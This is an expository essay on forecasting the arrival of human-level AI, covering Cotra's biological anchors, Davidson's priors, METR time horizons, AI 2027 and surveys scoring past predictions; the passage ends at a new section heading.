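The hardware forecasts estimated when a computer could run as fast as a brain. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when somebody could afford to train a machine to do what a brain does. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean that the world economy would grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year. Because this definition is based on economic effects, transformative AI need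 not arrive at the same time as human-level AI.

Cotra did not know how much computing the training would take, so she used several quantities from biology as "anchors". She used each anchor to estimate the number of arithmetic operations required, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing that a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
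| Neural network, short tasks | Training a network of about the brain's size, with seconds or minutes per example | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with about 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with weeks to years per example | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
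| None of these | More than any of the anchors | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed, assumed to be 10¹⁵ operations per second (between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's), by about a billion seconds of childhood to get 10²⁴ operations. Cotra increased this figure before using it, because machines learn less efficiently than children. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all animals together had done about 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, a total of 10⁴¹, which is 10¹⁷ times the unadjusted lifetime figure.

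Most of her weight was on the neural network anchors. Suppose, for illustration, that a network does 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples, and that each example takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Training it then takes

10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10³⁴ operations.

Cotra then estimated when a company could pay for this. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit a limit set by the size of the economy. In 2025, a billion dollars would buy the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms of 2020. Reaching 10³⁴ takes a further factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Cheaper computing and better algorithms supply 0.4 doublings a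 year each, and higher spending supplies 0.5, so the wait is

23.25 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 17.9 years,

which gives a date of about 2043. Combining all the anchors in this way, Cotra arrived at a median of about 2050, and thought that a reasonable person might put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

Her method assumes that the neural networks of 2020, with enough computing power, could already do the job, and that new ideas only make training cheaper. It doesn't account for the need for a fundamental idea that nothing could replace, except perhaps in the 10% she reserved for "none of these".

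### Yudkowsky's attack and the replies

Yudkowsky criticized the report in a December 2021 essay whose title called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He pointed to Moravec, who had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict machines of human power by about 2010. More fundamentally, he argued that the computing a task requires depends on the method, and that engineers would not build intelligence the way evolution did. He noted that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

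He also thought progress would come from methods nobody had yet invented, as it had with the transformer in 2017, so a forecast based on the methods of 2020 could not be right. When pressed for a direction, he said Cotra's dates were too late. He recalled a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which in 2020 meant 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set rough bounds rather than find the exact year. He argued that if training on the scale of all evolution would be affordable within the century, and was probably far more than anyone needed, then human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2100. This is a fair use of the evolution anchor, which allows for a very inefficient search for the right design. But it assumes that somebody would know how to set up such a search, and that a simulated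 environment could do for a machine what the real one did for animals.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate research would count as transformative, and that training on short tasks might be enough to produce it.

Later evidence shows where the calculation went wrong. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed to train a language model about every eight months, not every two to three years. That is 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4. Putting it into the example from 2025 onwards gives

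23.25 / (0.4 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 9.7 years,

and moves the date from about 2043 to about 2035, with no change to the anchors. The writer Scott Alexander, looking back in early 2026, also blamed the late date mainly on algorithms that improved faster than Cotra had assumed. He thought that most of her other premises had held up well.

Yudkowsky can take some credit for saying that new ideas would matter more than the report allowed and that its dates were too late. In a public argument in 2025, he added that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say something wrong, and that he blamed the foundation more than Cotra. Cotra's defenders answered that she had foreseen billion-dollar training runs when many forecasters expected far less spending. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had published few dates of his own, apart from a 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

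A funder deciding which research to support could not do much with "I don't know". Cotra's 2020 report gave separate figures for the price of computing, the rate of improvement in algorithms and the amount companies would spend, so others could find and replace a wrong one. But nobody could have known at the time, from the report's biological anchors, which figure would be wrong.

### Counting the years of failure

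Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to use as little information as possible. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asked what chance this person should give to human-level AI by the end of 2036.

Davidson started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who knows only that it has risen N days in a row should put the chance at (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule assumes that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. When the rule is applied to AI, each year is a trial, and every year so far has been a failure.

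Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Davidson let the forecaster choose that starting figure. If the chance in the first year is p and n years have failed, the chance for the next year is 1/(1/p + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over m further years makes most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed since 1956 without success, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. If the chance of success in the first year is set at 1/2, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. If the first-year chance is set at 1/300, the result is 16/379, or about 4%.

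| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years of effort | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson rejected Laplace's starting figure because it implied a 91% chance that the Dartmouth workshop and its successors would finish the job within ten years, which was unreasonably high. To choose a better figure, he listed 11 major scientific and technical achievements. Their median time to completion was 75 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/76 in his model. But the list contains only projects that succeeded, so it has the same bias as the stories about Rutherford and the Wrights. He also considered how rarely a technology has transformed work and society. He settled on a range of 1/1,000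 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called his arguments for these figures fairly weak.

He also tried counting effort instead of years. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work that researchers have done, his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each trial is instead an increase in computing, the estimate is 15%, because he expected computing to grow very quickly. He combined these versions, allowed a 10% chance that the goal is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found reasonable gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

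The answer depends mostly on the starting figure, but the calculation shows that decades of failure are weaker evidence that human-level AI is far away than people often assume. For someone who began with a chance of 1/300 a year, 64 failures reduce it only to 1/364. Only someone who had expected quick success should become much more pessimistic after decades of failure. Suppose an enthusiast in 1956 gave an 80% chance that Laplace's rule was right and a 20% chance that human-level AI was impossible. Laplace's rule gives 64 straight failures a chance of only 1 in 65, so by 2020 the enthusiast should have been about 94% sure that human-level AI was impossible.

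Critics objected that no particular year was a "first trial" and that the chance of success is not the same every year. Davidson accepted that a constant chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with ones in which researchers must complete several steps in order, like the model of missing breakthroughs. After a few decades, the yearly chances agreed within a factor of two, because by then only one step may remain.

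A more serious weakness is that the method ignores everything researchers have achieved. Davidson listed this weakness, and thought in 2021 that it made his near-term estimates too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near human level. By 2026, the same omission made them too low. The estimates in the table's last column are lower than those in the column before it because six more years have passed without success and fewer remain, even though machines learned to converse, write software and prove famous theorems in those six years. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and by 2026 that evidence mattered far more than the starting point.

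### How long a task can a machine finish?

Since 2025 the most widely used evidence of this kind has come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

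METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is roughly

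1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The first study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. The new models of 2026 exceeded the test's range, and in May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty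 and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be less than 40. Seven weeks later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is at the top of what she expected.

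The trend gives a date once you choose how long a task a human-level machine must be able to finish. The results below start from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon required | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| A forty-year career | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

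At the faster rate, task length grows from a month to a whole career in less than three years. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the right threshold precisely, provided the trend continues and the tasks represent the work people do. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used the trend to suggest a median of about three years to human-level AI, although its author expected the pace to slow.

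Extrapolating the trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. If past progress required new ideas, the assumption is that researchers will keep finding them at the same rate. If it required only more computing and training, the assumption is that no new ideas will be needed.

### Is the trend real?

METR's time-horizon measurements are much less precise than they look when reported as a single number. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at between about five and 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". At the current rate of growth, a difference that large would shift a forecast by about 13 months. METR (2026) also found that reasonable changes to the statistical model could move a horizon by 10% to 20%.

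The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and for tasks that some of them failed. Differences between people could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

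The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same (METR, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than ones that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration then. It cannot explain the rapid growth since, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

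All of this concerns software and similar work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates in several other fields, so a horizon 100 times shorter might mean a delay of only about two years at the current pace. But nobody has shown that every kind of intellectual work follows the trend.

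METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people who set the times were new to each task, like contractors on their first day, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project. When METR judged the models' work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, the models performed substantially worse.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use the time horizon was *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. In its month-by-month story, a leading company develops AI in early 2027 that codes better than the company's best engineers, uses it to speed up its own research, and has a superintelligent machine by the end of the year. The authors said that 2027 was roughly the most likely year, and that it could well take longer.

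One of their models assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so long tasks should become easier to add. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. An unlimited number take

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

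The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal pointed this out and objected that the model gave early dates almost regardless of how capable current systems were. The authors accepted several of the criticisms and began to rebuild the model.

The first results also fell below their curve. In August 2025 the forum commenter tdko noted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, while the curve required four hours by the end of the year. The best model METR measured in 2025 reached about half an hour. In December the authors published a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later, in the early 2030s. They moved their dates earlier again in 2026, after METR's trend sped up.

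In the story, people don't have to find all the missing techniques, because AI built with existing methods gets good enough at programming and experiments to discover the rest. This is a serious reply to the argument from missing methods, because the time human researchers would need would no longer be a guide to the date. The story had AI speeding up the leading company's research by half in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic.

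The same METR update that found week-long horizons also tested whether models could supply new ideas. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, which is part of its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take years to see that the choice was good.

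## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since 1950, people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and many of their deadlines have passed, though METR's time-horizon forecasts are still too new to judge. The famous early forecasts failed. A 1972 poll suggests that most researchers were more cautious, at least by then, although people often take the famous forecasts as the view of the whole field.

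### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

In February 1973, Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie wrote that "an objective basis is lacking at present" for such predictions, so he could only record opinions. Muehlhauser gives the answers as percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

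| Expected wait | Share of answers | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, with hardly anyone choosing an earlier date. The first two groups were wrong, though even these optimists were fairly cautious. The largest group, which chose more than 50 years, was right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022. If the sample was typical, the scientists who told Lighthill around the time of the survey to expect an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s were a small minority.

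Treating the shares as probabilities gives a forecast of 27% by 1992 and 59% by 2022. Under Brier's rule the two scores are

0.27² = 0.07 and 0.59² = 0.35,

an average of 0.21. This is slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and Good's 1965 forecast scored worse than that. But the comparison is rough, because the poll apparently did not ask the scientists how confident they were.

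In *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015), Katja Grace pointed out that the median answer, 50 years, was a longer wait than almost any later survey had found. There seem to have been only five possible answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Nobody now knows who ran the poll or how they picked the 67 respondents. The poll also came 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, so it cannot show what the field thought when Simon gave his talk in 1957.

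The people who published predictions were more optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looked at six public forecasts made before 1980 and found that all six gave a shorter wait than 30 years, the median for a collection that runs up to the 2010s. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been

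(1/2)⁶ = 0.016,

or less than 2%. The famous quotations therefore give a poor idea of what the average researcher expected, at least by 1972.

### Ninety-five collected predictions

That collection began at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster put the chance of AI at 50% if one was given. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, or for one slightly below human level, they used that date unchanged.

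One joke about the field is that AI is always about 20 years away, and the data gave it some support. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

The other joke is the Maes-Garreau law, according to which people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each expected death, about 17% would have fallen that close, so the data give little support to the law.

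The experts also disagreed with one another, often by 50 years or more. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala. Psychologists have found that experts do best at tasks they repeat often, can break into parts, and get quick feedback on, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost no feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind" from "insight". People can predict fairly well how long a project will take if it needs only work and money, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could have given a good date, but the problem's age turned out to be a poor guide to how soon it would be solved.

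One of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments about AI predictions was wrong. They concluded that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the fifteen that had already failed, because the failures looked much like the full set in how far ahead they set their dates. AI Impacts objected that this comparison suffers from selection bias. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are therefore 10-year predictions, compared with a third of the full set, even though forecasters' habits have not changed. If the failures instead look like the full set, forecasters' habits must have changed.

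AI Impacts then compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. This is a better reason for suspicion, since we might expect forecasters who were learning from events to change their estimates. But it is not conclusive, because someone who thinks the chance is the same every year can reasonably predict the same wait each time, like the person rolling a 20-sided die.

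Muehlhauser's more basic objection was that the predictions came from too few social circles. He sorted 65 forecasts by individuals and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who had known one another since the 1990s, mostly through the same mailing lists, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the institute that paid for the search. A search that started from machine-learning researchers might have produced different results.

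Muehlhauser also found that the collection had only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations of computing power. So the joke that experts have always said AI is 20 years away has almost no support for two of the decades it covers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone in a defined group. The longest series, led by Grace, has questioned people who published at major AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with those from 2016. Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the 2016 survey replied.

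All three surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the researchers called high-level machine intelligence. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper. Other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
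|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change in the sample does not explain the shift.

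A separate survey in 2019 also found little change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% date of 2060 from researchers new to the survey. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before large language models began to improve rapidly.

The dates for occupations were 69 years later than the dates for tasks in 2023, and more than 100 years later in 2022. The two columns should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficulties that did not come to mind when they were asked about "every task".

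A smaller change in wording also affected the answers greatly. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. If the researchers had held firm views about the date, the form of the question should have mattered much less.

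Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves, so it is not a date that a typical respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The average also hides wide disagreement. Although the respondents were experts in building AI, most had spent little time on the question of when it would reach human level, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

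These surveys are out of date, since even the newest came before AI systems that could work on their own for hours. But some of their forecasts of smaller achievements can be checked. Hans (2017), in *When Machines Overtake Us*, reports that the 2016 respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. The translation forecast was roughly right, and ChatGPT could write a good school essay by the end of 2022. Driverless trucks have carried freight on some American roads, but they have not generally replaced drivers.

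The 2023 respondents forecast AI's progress in mathematics poorly. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. They put both mathematical tasks in the 2040s at the earliest, but AI did them within three years of the survey.

### Forecasts due within a few years

Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge, because the questions are precise and the results come soon. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. One was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. The best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, close to what they had expected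 three years later.

The forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to medicine. They expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about a test of whether image recognition programs could resist pictures altered to fool them. Steinhardt reported that his own predictions for the benchmarks where progress was fast had been even lower.

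A larger test began that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament the institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate. Others were "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

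Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported the probabilities they had assigned to AI scoring as high as it did by June 2025. The third benchmark, QuALITY, tests understanding of long texts.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

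Many of these forecasters made their predictions after the surprising MATH result of June 2022 and still underestimated later progress. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

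The superforecasters' usual methods may have made their AI forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters tend to take the outside view and expect slow change, which works well for questions about wars and elections. The outside view also worked well for Lighthill in 1972, but it is much less useful when a new method is improving faster than anything in the historical record.

A more recent group of forecasters did better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

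| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
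| Annual revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the benchmark forecasts, those for machine learning and mathematics were almost exact, and only the one for fixing software was too high. Forecasts about the world outside the tests were much less accurate. One was for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the survey gave forecasters an outdated starting value. But even from the true starting value of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many forecasters expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

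The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is about what someone would get by saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but forecasters found these harder to predict than the benchmark scores.

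These 421 people were not typical. Most heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their good forecasts of benchmark results show that some people could predict a year of AI progress quite well, but not that forecasters in general had learned to.

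In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began surveying a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

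The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the question was settled 14 years before the deadline. The Brier scores are 0.16 for a forecast of 60%, 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%. These scores don't account for timing. If we assume the chance of success is the same in each year that the problems remain unsolved, the median expert's 60% over about 15 years implies only about a 9% chance of success in the first 18 months. The 81% forecast implies about 15%, so even the optimists would have been surprised by success this soon.

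Readers can also misunderstand accurate survey results. The panel's launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and the institute corrected its summary. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

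### Too soon, then too late

The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s gave dates that were too early, while many forecasts of AI test scores since about 2020 have been too low. Anyone who concluded from the early forecasts that AI always disappoints would have made these later ones even less accurate.

Simon and Minsky set dates for broad achievements without a method that could produce them. The forecasters of 2021 instead predicted scores on existing tests, for neural networks that already worked and that companies were spending heavily to improve. They had to judge how far a known method would go, and many underestimated it. Fast progress is also easier on benchmarks, because companies know exactly what the tests measure and can train their systems to do well on them.

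Forecasts of when AI would do practical work have continued to be too early. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since neural networks would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. Several carmakers promised driverless cars by about 2020, but by then only a few robotaxis were carrying passengers, in small areas. Musk's prediction in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 was also wrong.

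Since 2020, AI forecasts have been too slow on some subjects and too fast on others. Competition mathematics, written exams, hacking and AI companies' revenue advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Household robots and driving, which require a machine to cope with the physical world, have progressed more slowly than many expected. Forecasters also expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics had. Epoch thought the 2025 results largely supported this, with revenue as a possible exception.

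Nobody can yet say whether recent dates for human-level AI are too early or too late, since most are still in the future. But forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. The researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Cotra's date moved from about 2050 to 2040. Grace and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

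This pattern is a mild sign that the previous dates were too late. Forecasters who have used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any revision they could foresee. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters were slow to accept the evidence. The sign is only mild because they were all reacting to the same few events, and because AI 2027 postponed its dates in 2025 before moving them earlier again.

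### From one year to thirty

The 2025 survey can be used to test whether people who can predict AI a year ahead should also be trusted on when human-level AI will arrive, because its forecasters disagreed about that date. Those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected a longer wait, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects a wait of decades, disagree largely about whether good benchmark results bring human-level AI much closer, and another year of results cannot settle that. The Forecasting Research Institute met the same problem in its tournament, where accuracy on the short-range questions showed no clear relationship with people's views about the long-term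 dangers of AI.

A year is also too short to reveal some large differences. Suppose one forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year and another thinks the chance is 8%. After a year without it, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0064, both close to perfect. Over 30 years, though, the first forecaster's chance adds up to

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45,

or 45%, and the second's to 92%.

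Small errors in a trend grow in a similar way. If one person thinks some measure of AI doubles every 12 months and another thinks it doubles every eight, their forecasts for next year differ by a factor of 1.4, which could easily be lost in measurement noise. Their forecasts for 30 years ahead differ by a factor of about 33,000. Cotra made a larger error of this kind in estimating how fast algorithms improve.

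Very few studies have scored forecasts over decades. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about events up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast for borders, where the specialists had shown no advantage in the short run. So short-range skill can be some guide to long-range skill, at least for things that change as slowly as borders and nuclear arsenals.

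AI changes quickly, and a 30-year forecast made in 1990 would have had to allow for the revival of neural networks, cheap graphics chips and the transformer. A good record on one-year forecasts still shows that a forecaster follows the evidence and states honest probabilities, which is a reason to prefer their view over that of someone with a bad record or none. But it mostly measures how well they extrapolate progress in existing methods, and the date of human-level AI also depends on whether those methods are enough to reach it.

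## How could anyone tell that the basic techniques had been found?

Building human-level AI would prove that the techniques used were enough, but forecasters would like to know sooner. Neural networks are the best test case. Researchers had a simple version in 1958 and a way to train deeper ones by 1986, but most experts expected little from them until after 2012.

### The perceptron and its limits

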